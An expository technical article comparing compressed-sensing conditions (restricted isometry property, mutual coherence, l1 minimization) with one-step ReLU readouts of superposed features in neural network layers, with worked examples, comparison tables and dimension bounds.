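# Compressed-sensing conditions and the one-step readout of superposed features in neural networks

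## How do compressed sensing and a network layer each read features from a packed vector?

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. A layer's state is a list of d numbers, called its activations, so at most d features can each have a direction perpendicular to all the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that when features were rare enough, the networks stored more than d of them by letting their directions overlap.

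Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a long vector from a shorter one when most of the long vector's entries are zero. Reading features from a packed vector looks similar, but the decoders differ. The best-known compressed-sensing theorems assume a decoder that solves an optimization problem, while a single network layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. This difference matters when two quantities from the theorems, the restricted isometry property and mutual coherence, are used to test whether a network's features are readable.

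### The linear model

Write z for the list of m feature values and A for the d × m matrix whose columns a_1, …, a_m are the feature directions. The activations are then

h = Az = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m, with m > d.

An active feature adds its direction, scaled by the feature's value, to the activations. This step from features to activations is linear, but the features may be complicated functions of the input.

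Recovering z from h means solving d equations in m unknowns, which infinitely many z satisfy. Sparsity makes recovery possible. A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero, and we assume that k is much smaller than m. For example, most texts aren't in French, and most French texts don't mention a dog.

For example, a layer can represent five features in four dimensions. The first four feature directions are the coordinate axes, and the fifth is a_5 = (½, ½, ½, ½), which also has length 1. The directions satisfy one linear relation, a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 = 2a_5, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, −2) to the feature vector z leaves the activations unchanged. If only features 1 and 2 are on, each with value 1, the activations are h = (1, 1, 0, 0). The feature vector (0, 0, −1, −1, 2) gives the same activations, but it has three nonzero entries instead of two.

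That difference in sparsity is enough to identify the true vector. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review a simple test that uses the spark of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Two different feature vectors with the same activations differ by a vector that A sends to zero, and such a vector has at least spark(A) nonzero entries. So any solution with fewer than spark(A)/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest one. In the example the spark is 5, so h determines z whenever at most two features are active. This is a property of A alone and does not provide a way to find z.

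### ℓ1 minimization

The obvious procedure is to look for the sparsest z that fits. As Bruckstein and colleagues explain, that means trying subsets of columns one after another, the number of subsets grows exponentially with m, and the problem is NP-hard in general. The standard way out is to replace the count of nonzero entries by the sum of their absolute values:

minimize |z′_1| + … + |z′_m| over all z′ with Az′ = h.

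This is ℓ1 minimization, also known as basis pursuit. It is a convex problem, and a linear program can solve it. In the example with features 1 and 2 active, the candidates are (1+t, 1+t, t, t, −2t), whose absolute values sum to 2|1+t| + 4|t|. This sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the true vector.

Another option is to minimize the sum of squares, which has the closed-form solution Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹h. This is a fixed matrix times h, so a network layer could compute it easily. But it decodes sparse features poorly, because squaring penalizes a few large entries more than many small ones. The table shows the results of both decoders on three inputs, along with the plain inner products of h with the five feature directions, which are used later.

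| Active features | h | ℓ1 minimization | Least squares | Inner products a_i·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1) |

ℓ1 minimization gets all three right. Both linear methods give feature 5 the same value in every row, whether it is on or off.

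The ℓ1 decoder manages this because it is nonlinear in h. The activations in the first two rows sum to (1, 1, 1, 1). A linear decoder would have to return the sum of its two earlier answers, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), but ℓ1 minimization returns (0, 0, 0, 0, 2), which has an ℓ1 norm of 2 instead of 4. This answer is wrong if four features really were active, but four is more than can be recovered in this example anyway. The estimate for feature 1 fell from 1 to 0, although the only change was adding features 3 and 4, whose directions are perpendicular to a_1. The constraint Az′ = h ties all m entries together, so the value ℓ1 assigns to one feature depends on how well every other feature could account for the same activations.

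### The two conditions, and what they guarantee

When does ℓ1 minimization return the true z? The restricted isometry property (RIP), which Candès and Tao introduced, gives one answer. A matrix has the RIP of order k with constant δ_k, a number between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ_k)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖z‖² for every k-sparse z,

where ‖z‖² is the squared length, the sum of the squared entries. Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, give an equivalent form: for any k columns of A, the matrix of their inner products has all its eigenvalues between 1 − δ_k and 1 + δ_k. Any handful of columns, in other words, behaves almost like a set of perpendicular unit vectors, even though the full set of m can't be perpendicular.

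The best-known guarantee, from Candès (2008), *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, is that ℓ1 minimization recovers every k-sparse z exactly if δ_2k < √2 − 1, about 0.414. The order is 2k because the difference between two k-sparse vectors can have 2k nonzero entries, and A must not map that difference to zero. In *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, Cai, Wang and Xu prove that δ_k < 0.307 is also enough. They also construct a matrix with δ_k = (k−1)/(2k−1), which is below one half, for which recovery of some k-sparse vectors is impossible, so there is little room to raise the bound on δ_k.

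Matrices with this property are easy to generate at random. Suppose the entries of A are independent, and are either Gaussian with variance 1/d or ±1/√d with equal probability. Baraniuk and colleagues prove that, for any chosen δ, the RIP then holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−c₂d) as long as k ≤ c₁d/log(m/k), where c₁ and c₂ depend only on δ. This condition requires d to be at least of order k log(m/k).

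The proof is a counting argument. A random matrix roughly preserves the length of any one vector, and the probability that it fails to do so shrinks exponentially in d. There are at most (em/k)^k ways to choose which k features are active, and for each choice, checking a grid of (12/δ)^k test vectors is enough to bound the distortion of all the others. The total failure probability is small once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). For a million features with 20 active at once, k log(m/k) is about 216, so the required d is a constant times 216. This dense packing makes the comparison with superposition attractive.

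For a matrix that somebody hands you, such as one from a trained network, the RIP is much less convenient. Ben-Haim (2010), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees*, notes that evaluating the constants is NP-hard in general. Mutual coherence is the cheap alternative. It is the largest overlap between any two columns,

μ = max over i ≠ j of |a_i·a_j| / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖),

and computing it takes one inner product per pair. The guarantee that goes with it dates from Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*: ℓ1 minimization recovers every k-sparse z if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. With μ = 0.1, that covers up to five active features.

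The guarantee based on μ is convenient but restrictive. Bruckstein and colleagues report that if A consists of two orthonormal bases side by side, μ cannot fall below 1/√d. With d = 1024, the best case is μ = 1/32, and the guarantee covers at most 16 active features. This limit grows like √d, whereas the RIP guarantee allows the number of active features, k, to grow almost in proportion to d.

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the five-feature example μ = ½, so the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature. For unit-length columns δ_2 equals μ, which makes δ_2 = ½ as well. This exceeds 0.414, so Candès's condition doesn't cover even one active feature. Yet checking the possible pairs confirms that ℓ1 minimization recovers every input with two active features whose values are both positive.

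Each guarantee concerns a matrix together with a decoder. The RIP inequality bounds how much a matrix changes the lengths of sparse vectors, so recovering feature values also requires a decoder and a proof about that decoder. Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2009), in *Compressed Sensing*, describe recovery as proven for matrices that satisfy conditions "dictated by the method of analysis". Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, proves that a single condition is enough both for ℓ1 minimization and for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks one column at a time and removes its contribution before picking the next, but each decoder needed its own proof. Baraniuk and colleagues state the central question of the field as a search for good encoder–decoder pairs, and they add that for their theoretical purposes one may assume the best conceivable decoder, which one cannot do for a neural network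 layer.

### The one-step readout

A neuron in the next layer computes an inner product of its weights with h, adds a constant, and applies a function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Used to read feature i, it gives the estimate

ẑ_i = ReLU(b_i·h + c_i),

where b_i is the readout direction and c_i the bias. Substituting h = Az shows what the neuron receives:

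b_i·h = (b_i·a_i) z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (b_i·a_j) z_j.

The first term on the right-hand side is the signal, and the sum is interference from other active features. The coefficients form the m × m interference matrix M = BᵀA, where the columns of B are the readout directions. Ideally, M would be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But M has rank at most d, and m > d, so some interference is unavoidable for any choice of B.

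A readout is tied if b_i = a_i, so that the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. Elhage and colleagues use this form in their main toy model, which in the present notation is ReLU(AᵀAz + c). An untied readout chooses b_i freely, which can greatly reduce interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. If we choose a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8) for their example, a tied readout of "cat" picks up 0.6 from every happy text. The untied direction b_cat = (1, −0.75) removes this interference because its inner product is 1 with a_cat and 0 with a_happy. A clean readout requires b_i to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' a_j, but the a's may overlap among themselves.

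The bias and the ReLU also reduce interference. Elhage and colleagues note that when only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference on the others to zero, and a negative bias can push small positive interference below zero so that the ReLU removes it too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two features in a single dimension. With a_1 = 1 and a_2 = −1, the hidden value is h = z_1 − z_2, so ReLU(h) returns exactly z_1 and ReLU(−h) returns exactly z_2 unless both features are active. As the features become rarer, the share of each feature's variance that the ReLU readout explains approaches 100 percent, while the share for the best linear readout without a ReLU stays at half.

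What a one-step readout can't do is weigh explanations against each other. The neuron for feature i produces its number without access to any other neuron's result. The last column of the table shows the consequence: feature 5 reads 1 when it is on, and it also reads 1 when features 1 and 2 are on instead. An untied direction doesn't help. The activations for features 1 and 2 and the activations for features 3 and 4 add up to exactly twice a_5, so for any b at all,

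b·(1, 1, 0, 0) + b·(0, 0, 1, 1) = 2(b·a_5).

At least one of the two inputs without feature 5 therefore gives a reading as high as feature 5 does alone, so no threshold can separate the inputs with feature 5 from those without it. Adding a bias and a ReLU can't fix this, because they never reverse the order of two readings. Garg and colleagues use the same observation for increasing activation functions in general. ℓ1 minimization reads all these inputs correctly from the same A and h.

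Elhage and colleagues give the usual reason for requiring a network to read features in a single step. A typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinearity, so if the previous layer represents a feature as a direction, a neuron can "select it" and let it excite or inhibit that neuron consistently. A feature that takes several layers to unpack isn't available for computation until after those layers. This restriction applies only to a single layer. Researchers have built deep networks that perform sparse recovery, and a trained model could use some of its layers this way, though Elhage and colleagues' intuition is that codes needing several layers to read are inefficient.

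Garg and colleagues quote the "select it" passage as an example of two claims that are often conflated. Linear representation means that h = Az, while linear accessibility means that an inner product with h recovers each feature. Activations can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. The number of dimensions needed for linear access on every k-sparse input grows roughly with k² rather than k.

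### What *Toy Models of Superposition* makes of compressed sensing

Elhage and colleagues recognized that the decoders differ. They first cite compressed sensing as one of two mathematical reasons to find superposition plausible (the other is that high-dimensional spaces have room for exponentially many almost-perpendicular directions). Later they list the differences between compressed sensing and their toy model, starting with the decoder. Compressed sensing solves an optimization problem with general techniques, whereas the toy model must use a neural network layer. They describe compressed sensing algorithms as "in principle, much more powerful".

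The toy model differs from compressed sensing in other ways. Compressed sensing measures sparsity by the number of nonzero entries. In the toy model, each feature is zero with some probability, so the number of active features varies from input to input. The toy model also learns its matrix, and training often shrinks some features' vectors to nearly zero length so that others are easier to recover. One such vector is enough to break the RIP, the kind of property that compressed sensing requires of its matrix. The features also differ in importance, so training may reduce accuracy on one to improve it on another.

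"Toy Models of Superposition" validly applies a lower bound from compressed sensing to its toy model, because if no decoder can recover z from too few dimensions, a single layer can't either. The proof in its appendix assumes that the toy model reconstructs its inputs to within a small error and that its encoding matrix has the RIP. Under these assumptions, the toy model can be used in a compressed-sensing algorithm that keeps the k largest outputs to identify the active features, then solves for the values that reproduce h. A known lower bound for such algorithms then requires d to be of order at least k log(m/k). If each feature is active a fixed share of the time, k grows in proportion to m, so the number of features can be at most proportional to d. At one percent activity, the limit is about 22 features per dimension, times a constant that the argument doesn't specify.

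The RIP and coherence theorems show that ℓ1 minimization succeeds, but the success of a powerful decoder is no evidence that a weaker one will succeed. Elhage and colleagues come close to relying on that inference in a footnote explaining why they read features out with the transpose of the encoding matrix. They observe that the transpose would be the exact inverse if the matrix were orthonormal, and say their intuition from compressed sensing is that the matrix will be "almost orthonormal" in Candès and Tao's sense, which is the RIP. The RIP applies to any few columns at a time, whereas the transpose readout of one feature is subject to interference from whichever of the other m − 1 features are active. They offer their intuition as motivation, not as a theorem, and add that the choice works empirically.

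The paper also describes a use of compressed sensing that needs no one-step readout. Someone who already knows the feature directions could run a sparse-recovery algorithm on a network's activations from outside and "unfold" them into separate features. This analyst can solve as many linear programs as she likes, so the classical guarantees apply if the matrix meets their conditions. The network's next layer can't run such an algorithm because it has to read the features in one step.

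For that layer the problem is as follows. Fix an encoding matrix A with more columns than rows, and fix a set of allowed inputs, for instance all z with entries 0 or 1 and at most k ones. Do readout directions b_i and biases c_i exist such that

|ReLU(b_i·Az + c_i) − z_i| < ε

for every feature i and every allowed z, or at least for nearly all z when the inputs are random? And if one knows δ_2k or μ for the matrix A, does that settle the answer?

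## Are RIP and low coherence sufficient or necessary for a one-step readout?

Both conditions are sufficient for a tied readout if their constants are small enough. But the RIP constant has to shrink as more features become active, which ℓ1 minimization doesn't require. Neither condition is necessary once the readout directions can differ from the feature directions. The exact condition is on the interference matrix M = BᵀA and, unlike the RIP, is easy to check.

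### What the RIP guarantees

Suppose that features have values 0 or 1 and feature directions have length 1. If k features are active and feature i is not, a tied readout of feature i should return 0, but it returns the sum of the overlaps a_i·a_j over the active features j. How large can this sum be if A has the RIP?

Let G be the matrix of inner products of the k + 1 columns involved, which are a_i and the k active ones. The RIP of order k + 1 with constant δ puts all eigenvalues of G between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, so multiplying a vector by G − I gives a vector at most δ times as long. Write u for the vector with a single 1 in the position of feature i, and v for the vector with ones in the positions of the active features. These two vectors are perpendicular, so subtracting the identity changes nothing:

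|a_i·h| = |uᵀGv| = |uᵀ(G − I)v| ≤ δ‖u‖‖v‖ = δ√k.

The factor √k appears because the RIP bounds lengths, and a vector of k ones has length √k. The length of the feature vector grows with the number of active features, even though no single value exceeds 1.

If feature i is active together with k − 1 others, the same argument gives a reading of at least 1 − δ√(k−1). Some threshold is guaranteed to separate active from inactive features if 1 − δ√(k−1) > δ√k, which means δ < 1/(√k + √(k−1)), or about 1/(2√k). With 100 active features, δ has to be below about 0.05. Candès's guarantee for ℓ1 minimization only requires δ to be below 0.414, however many features are active.

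A smaller δ requires a larger d. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, note that a Gaussian random matrix has the RIP with high probability when k is at most a constant times δ²d/log m, so d has to be of order k log m/δ². For k below √m, log m is at most twice log(m/k), so the two logarithms are interchangeable up to a constant factor. Setting δ = 1/(2√k) then gives a d of order k² log(m/k). For 20 active features out of a million, the earlier figure of 216 (times a constant) rises to about 17,000. A tied readout that relies on the RIP therefore loses the near-linear growth in k that made compressed sensing look promising for superposition.

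### What low coherence guarantees

The argument from mutual coherence is shorter. Each active feature contributes at most μ to the reading of another feature, so the reading is at most kμ for an absent feature and differs from the true value by at most (k−1)μ for a present one. If kμ ≤ ε, every reading is within ε of the true value. Garg and colleagues use this argument to prove their upper bound on the number of dimensions required. The argument also holds for any feature values between −1 and 1.

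Deciding whether a feature is on or off requires less than recovering its exact value. With k active features and coherence μ, a threshold can separate active from inactive features if 1 − (k−1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is Donoho and Elad's condition for ℓ1 minimization, so for 0/1 features the coherence guarantee allows the same k for a one-step readout as for the linear program. The two conditions match only when the active features have equal values. If their values range from z_min to z_max, the condition for thresholding tightens to k < (1 + z_min/(μ z_max))/2, because interference from strong features can exceed the reading of a weak one. The ℓ1 guarantee doesn't depend on z_min/z_max.

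Low coherence also requires many dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that the Welch bound, a classical lower limit on the coherence of any m unit vectors in d dimensions, restricts what the condition kμ ≤ ε can certify. When m is at least 2d, μ can't fall below 1/√(2d), so the condition requires d ≥ k²/(2ε²). Random directions come close to this limit. For columns with random entries ±1/√d, Garg and colleagues show that d = (2/μ²)(2 log m + log(1/p)) keeps all overlaps below μ except with probability p. To threshold 20 active features out of a million, we need μ = 1/39, and with p at one percent the formula gives about 98,000 dimensions. The features are still in superposition, but with only about ten per dimension.

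Researchers in compressed sensing regard this dependence on k² as a weakness of coherence. They usually derive the RIP from coherence using Gershgorin's circle theorem. The theorem states that every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Applied to G, it gives δ_k ≤ (k−1)μ. Since μ is at least of order 1/√d, this can establish the RIP only for k up to about √d. Mixon (2012), in *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory*, calls this limit the "square-root bottleneck" and shows that it isn't always an artifact of the theorem. He constructs matrices with the lowest possible coherence that have the RIP for every k up to δ√d but lose it above √(2d), because they contain small sets of linearly dependent columns.

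### A matrix with the RIP that a tied readout misreads

The bound δ√k might still be pessimistic. The following example shows that it is not. Let e_0, e_1, …, e_k be perpendicular unit vectors, and set

a_j = e_j for j = 1, …, k, and a_0 = √(1−δ²) e_0 + (δ/√k)(e_1 + … + e_k).

Feature 0 overlaps each of the others by δ/√k, and the others don't overlap one another. The matrix G − I therefore has nonzero entries only in the row and column of feature 0. Its nonzero eigenvalues are δ and −δ, so A has the RIP of every order with constant at most δ.

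If k = 100, δ = 0.3 and features 1 to 100 are on, each of those features reads exactly 1. Feature 0 is off, but its overlap of 0.03 with each active feature gives it a reading of 100 × 0.03 = 3. A threshold above 3 would correct this error but would miss feature 0 when it is active alone, because it then reads only 1. ℓ1 minimization still recovers all of these inputs, because δ is below 0.414.

The example has as many dimensions as features, so it doesn't use superposition by itself, but it can be part of a layer that does. The layer can store these 101 features in 101 dimensions of their own and use the remaining dimensions for any wide matrix that has the RIP with constant at most 0.3. The squared lengths of the two parts add, so the combined matrix has the RIP with the same constant, and the readout of feature 0 is still 3.

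In this example, the readout of feature 0 fails once δ√k reaches 1. It fails at a smaller δ if a_0 leans toward k of the other directions and away from another k − 1, because interference can then also lower the reading when feature 0 is present. In that case, thresholding fails from δ = √k/(2k−1) onward. For k = 100 that is 0.0503, close to the certified limit of 0.0501. The RIP constant alone therefore cannot give a better guarantee for tied readouts of 0/1 features.

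Matrices of this form also appear in work on orthogonal matching pursuit, whose first step computes all the tied readings a_i·h and picks the largest in absolute value. In *A remark on the Restricted Isometry Property in Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012), the counterexample is an identity matrix with one tilted column attached. Its RIP constant is 1/√k. When the k untilted features are active, the absent feature reads 1, the same as the present ones, so the first step can pick it by mistake. *A Sharp Restricted Isometry Constant Bound of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2015) shows that the method recovers every k-sparse vector if δ_{k+1} < 1/√(k+1) and can fail when the two are equal. *Improved Bounds on the Restricted Isometry Constant for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2014) proves that it can also fail for every larger constant below 1. The limit for matching pursuit is about twice the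 limit for thresholding, since its first step needs only one correct feature and later steps can find the rest. But both limits shrink with k in the same way, because of the same inner products.

An untied readout removes all the interference in this example. The vector b_0 = e_0/√(1−δ²) has inner product 1 with a_0 and 0 with all the other directions. For δ = 0.3, it has length 1.05 and makes an angle of about 17 degrees with a_0, so a modest rotation removes an interference of 3. The other features need an even smaller correction. Because the 101 columns are linearly independent, there are directions b_i that make M the identity.

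With more features (m) than dimensions (d), the columns can't all be linearly independent, and even an untied readout can fail. Random matrices with d of order k log(m/k) have the RIP with constant 0.3, but any one-step readout that works on every k-sparse input needs d to grow almost as fast as k². So for large enough k and m, some matrices with the RIP can't be decoded by any one-step readout, tied or untied.

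### Accurate readouts without either condition

For a tied linear readout, weaker forms of both conditions are necessary. Suppose every reading is within ε of the truth for all k-sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1. If feature i is off and k others are set to 1 or −1 to match the signs of their overlaps with a_i, the reading for feature i is the sum of the k absolute overlaps. This sum must be below ε, so μ < ε and, by Gershgorin's theorem, δ_{k+1} < ε. An accurate tied readout therefore implies the RIP, but the RIP guarantees the same accuracy only if its constant is √k times smaller.

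This implication disappears when the readout is untied. Let T be any invertible d × d matrix, and replace the activations h by Th. The feature directions become the columns of TA. If the readout directions change from B to (T⁻¹)ᵀB, the new interference matrix is

BᵀT⁻¹TA = BᵀA = M.

Every reading stays the same, but the inner products between feature directions become AᵀTᵀTA, and a suitable T can change them almost arbitrarily. For example, stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 10 raises the overlap between the perpendicular directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 from 0 to 0.98 after normalization. Both features can still be read perfectly if the first coordinate of each readout direction is shrunk by the same factor. If there is no normalization step or nonlinearity before the next layer, that layer's weights can absorb the change, and the network computes the same function.

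ℓ1 minimization is just as indifferent to T, because Az′ = h and TAz′ = Th have the same solutions. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, describe the condition that is both necessary and sufficient for ℓ1 minimization to recover every k-sparse vector. For every nonzero vector that A sends to zero, the k largest entries must make up less than half of the sum of absolute values. This nullspace property depends only on which vectors A sends to zero, and T doesn't change those. The RIP and coherence of A measure angles and lengths in activation space, so they can fail for either decoder while decoding still works.

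Proposition 9 of Garg and colleagues shows how far an arrangement can depart from near-perpendicular directions. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_1, …, c_m, a\* and b\*, with all overlaps below μ, and set

a_i = c_i + λa\* and b_i = c_i + λb\*.

All feature directions share the component λa\*, and all readout directions share λb\*. These two shared components are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every c_i, so they contribute almost nothing to M. For i ≠ j, multiplying out b_i·a_j gives four small terms, which add up to at most (1+λ)²μ. The total error on a k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1 is then below k(1+λ)²μ, and choosing μ = ε/(k(1+λ)²) keeps it below ε. (The printed proof has 1 + λ² in place of (1+λ)² at this step, a slip that affects only the constant.)

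With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readout directions. But each feature's own readout direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its feature direction. The coherence μ is about 0.9 after normalization, so the coherence condition guarantees recovery only when a single feature is active. The RIP fails for any three normalized columns, since their inner-product matrix has an eigenvalue near 2.8. The readout is nevertheless accurate to ε for every k-sparse input. However, the overlaps among the c_i must be 16 times smaller than in the plain tied construction, which takes 256 times as many dimensions. The number of dimensions still grows as k² log m.

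Long vectors make this possible, as the directions a_i and b_i in the example have length √10. In Proposition 11, Garg and colleagues assume that no feature or readout direction is longer than γ and that the readout error stays below ε. The cosine between a_i and b_i must then be at least (1−ε)/γ², and the cosine between two feature directions is at most roughly

εγ² + √(1 − (1−ε)²/γ⁴).

As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, each readout direction must line up with its feature direction, and different features must become perpendicular. But the bound loosens quickly away from that limit. At γ = 1 and ε = 0.01 it permits overlaps of about 0.15, and with five percent more length it permits about 0.45. For 20 active features, the certificate kμ ≤ ε would require overlaps of at most 0.0005. Bounding the lengths rules out the nearly parallel arrangement of Proposition 9, but it doesn't make the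 certificate's level of coherence necessary.

### The exact condition for 0/1 features

Only the entries of M matter for a one-step readout, so the exact condition can be read off its rows. Consider feature i, and allow at most k active features in total. When feature i is present, its reading is lowest if the k − 1 other active features are those with the most negative interference. Let N_i be the sum of the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative entries in row i, leaving out the diagonal. When feature i is absent, its reading is highest if the active features are those with the most positive interference. Let P_i be the sum of the k largest positive entries off the diagonal. If a row has fewer entries of the required sign, the sum simply includes fewer. A threshold that separates present from absent exists if and only if

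M_ii − N_i > P_i.

Allowed inputs attain both extremes, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The two earlier guarantees bound N_i and P_i without requiring the value of each entry. Coherence replaces every entry with the largest in the matrix, while the RIP bounds a sum of k entries through the length of a vector.

A neuron with bias −t, where t is the threshold, then produces a positive output exactly when feature i is present. The size of that output still depends on which other features are active. If the next layer needs a value within ε of 1, the readings when feature i is present must also be close together. The row condition guarantees a correct on/off decision, and a second neuron that subtracts the excess can turn this into exactly 1.

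We can test the condition on three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that a tied ReLU readout recovers any single active feature exactly, at any strength. Here M has ones on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else, so P_i = 0. For k = 2, N_i = ½ and the condition becomes ½ > 0, which holds. With features 1 and 2 active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so any threshold between 0 and ½ classifies all three features correctly. For k = 3, N_i = 1 and the condition fails. No other decoder could succeed either, because the three directions sum to zero, so the activations are the same whether all the features are on or all are off.

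Coherence is ½ in this arrangement, so it certifies only k = 1. No other arrangement would do better, since the lowest possible coherence of N directions in a plane is cos(π/N) (Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank, 2011, *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing*). The RIP doesn't certify even k = 1 through Candès's guarantee, because δ_2 is ½, which is too large. The RIP of order 3 fails outright because the columns are dependent.

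Ordinary ℓ1 minimization also fails at k = 2. The activations for features 1 and 2 are a_1 + a_2 = −a_3, so the vector (0, 0, −1) produces the same activations with an ℓ1 norm of 1, while the true vector (1, 1, 0) has a norm of 2. Features that are either on or off can't have the value −1, but ordinary ℓ1 minimization allows it. If we allow only nonnegative values, the candidates are (1+t, 1+t, t) with t ≥ 0, and the smallest sum is at t = 0, the true vector. So part of the one-step readout's advantage here comes from information about signs, and a fair comparison gives both decoders that information. *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery for sparse signals with sign restrictions* (Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and Nemirovski, 2009) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for ℓ1 minimization to recover sparse signals under such restrictions. These are difficult to evaluate, so the paper also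 derives stricter sufficient conditions that can be checked.

The table compares three matrices: the five features in four dimensions from the earlier example, the three directions in the plane, and the tilted-column matrix with k = 100 and δ = 0.3. For each matrix, it shows the largest number of 0/1 features that can be active at once with each guarantee still applying or each decoder always succeeding.

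| | Five features in four dimensions | Three directions at 120° | Tilted column, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence μ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Coherence guarantee | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Candès's RIP guarantee for ℓ1 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Tied one-step readout | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Best untied one-step readout | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Ordinary ℓ1 minimization | 2 | 1 | 101 |
| Nonnegative ℓ1 minimization | 3 | 2 | 101 |

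The first two matrices show that μ and the RIP constants don't determine whether a one-step readout succeeds. Both have μ = ½ and δ_2 = ½, but with two active features, every one-step readout fails on the first, while the tied readout already succeeds on the second. The constant in Candès's guarantee for two active features, δ_4, is actually worse for the matrix that can be read (1) than for the one that can't (0.87). The difference comes from the signs of the overlaps. In the first matrix, four positive overlaps of ½ add up in the reading of feature 5, whereas all overlaps in the second matrix are negative and can only lower a reading. Coherence doesn't depend on these signs because it is defined with absolute values, and the RIP constants don't change if some of the columns switch sign.

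### The cost of checking

If the feature and readout directions are known, checking the row condition takes one matrix product and a search for the largest positive and negative entries in each row. The product needs about m²d multiplications, or 10¹⁵ for a million features in a thousand dimensions, which is little computation compared with training a large model.

For a given A, we can also efficiently check whether any suitable readout direction exists for each feature i. We minimize N_i + P_i over b_i, fixing the scale with b_i·a_i = 1. A sum of the k largest entries is a maximum of linear functions of b_i, so this is a linear program with roughly 2m auxiliary variables. Feature i has a one-step readout if and only if the minimum is below 1.

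Checking the RIP directly, by contrast, means computing eigenvalues for every choice of k columns, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 columns out of a million. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the best RIP constant and certifying the RIP for a given constant are both NP-hard. The exact nullspace condition for ℓ1 minimization is no easier to check.

In *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) independently proved that certifying the RIP is NP-hard. They start from a problem already known to be NP-hard, deciding whether an integer matrix has k linearly dependent columns. If the matrix has such columns, it maps some nonzero k-sparse vector to zero, so the RIP fails for every δ below 1. If it has none, the determinant of each k × k matrix of inner products between columns is a positive integer, which gives a small,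 known positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. After rescaling, the matrix then has the RIP for a suitable δ just below 1, so a fast test for the RIP would also solve the original problem.

A δ so close to 1 is useless for decoding, which left open whether useful constants might be easier to certify. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) proved that even approximate certification is NP-hard for every δ between 0 and 1. These are worst-case results, and Bandeira and colleagues note that some matrices are still easy to certify, for instance through coherence and Gershgorin's theorem when k is small.

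Ding and colleagues study the average case, where the task is to certify that a Gaussian matrix has the RIP, as it almost certainly does. For k up to order δ√(d/log m), checking the largest entry of AᵀA − I is enough, which is essentially a coherence check. For k well above √d, they give evidence that certification takes about m^(k²/d) time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. They prove this for algorithms that evaluate low-degree polynomials of the matrix entries, but extending it to all algorithms relies on a conjecture.

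The hard range thus begins at about k = √d. Up to logarithmic factors, a one-step readout that must work on every k-sparse input becomes impossible at the same point. Certifying the RIP is difficult mainly for matrices that pack features too densely for a single layer to read, although ℓ1 minimization can still recover them.

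## How many dimensions does a one-step readout need if it must never fail?

It needs roughly k² dimensions, where ℓ1 minimization needs roughly k. Garg and colleagues prove this for the best arrangement anyone could design. They choose the feature directions and the readout directions freely, and ask for the smallest d at which

|b_i·Az − z_i| < ε

for every feature i and every k-sparse z with values between −1 and 1. By their Theorem 2, a constant times k² log m/ε² dimensions are enough. By their Theorem 3, for fixed ε, d has to be at least a constant times

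(k²/log k) · log(m/k).

ℓ1 minimization gets by with a constant times k log(m/k) and returns exact values.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log k. Both depend on m only through its logarithm, so for fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with d. The number of features that can be active at once has a much larger effect on how many dimensions are needed. With 10,000 dimensions and ε = ½, the construction behind Theorem 2 stores about 70 billion features if five can be active at once, but if ten can be active it stores about 500, which is fewer than the number of dimensions.

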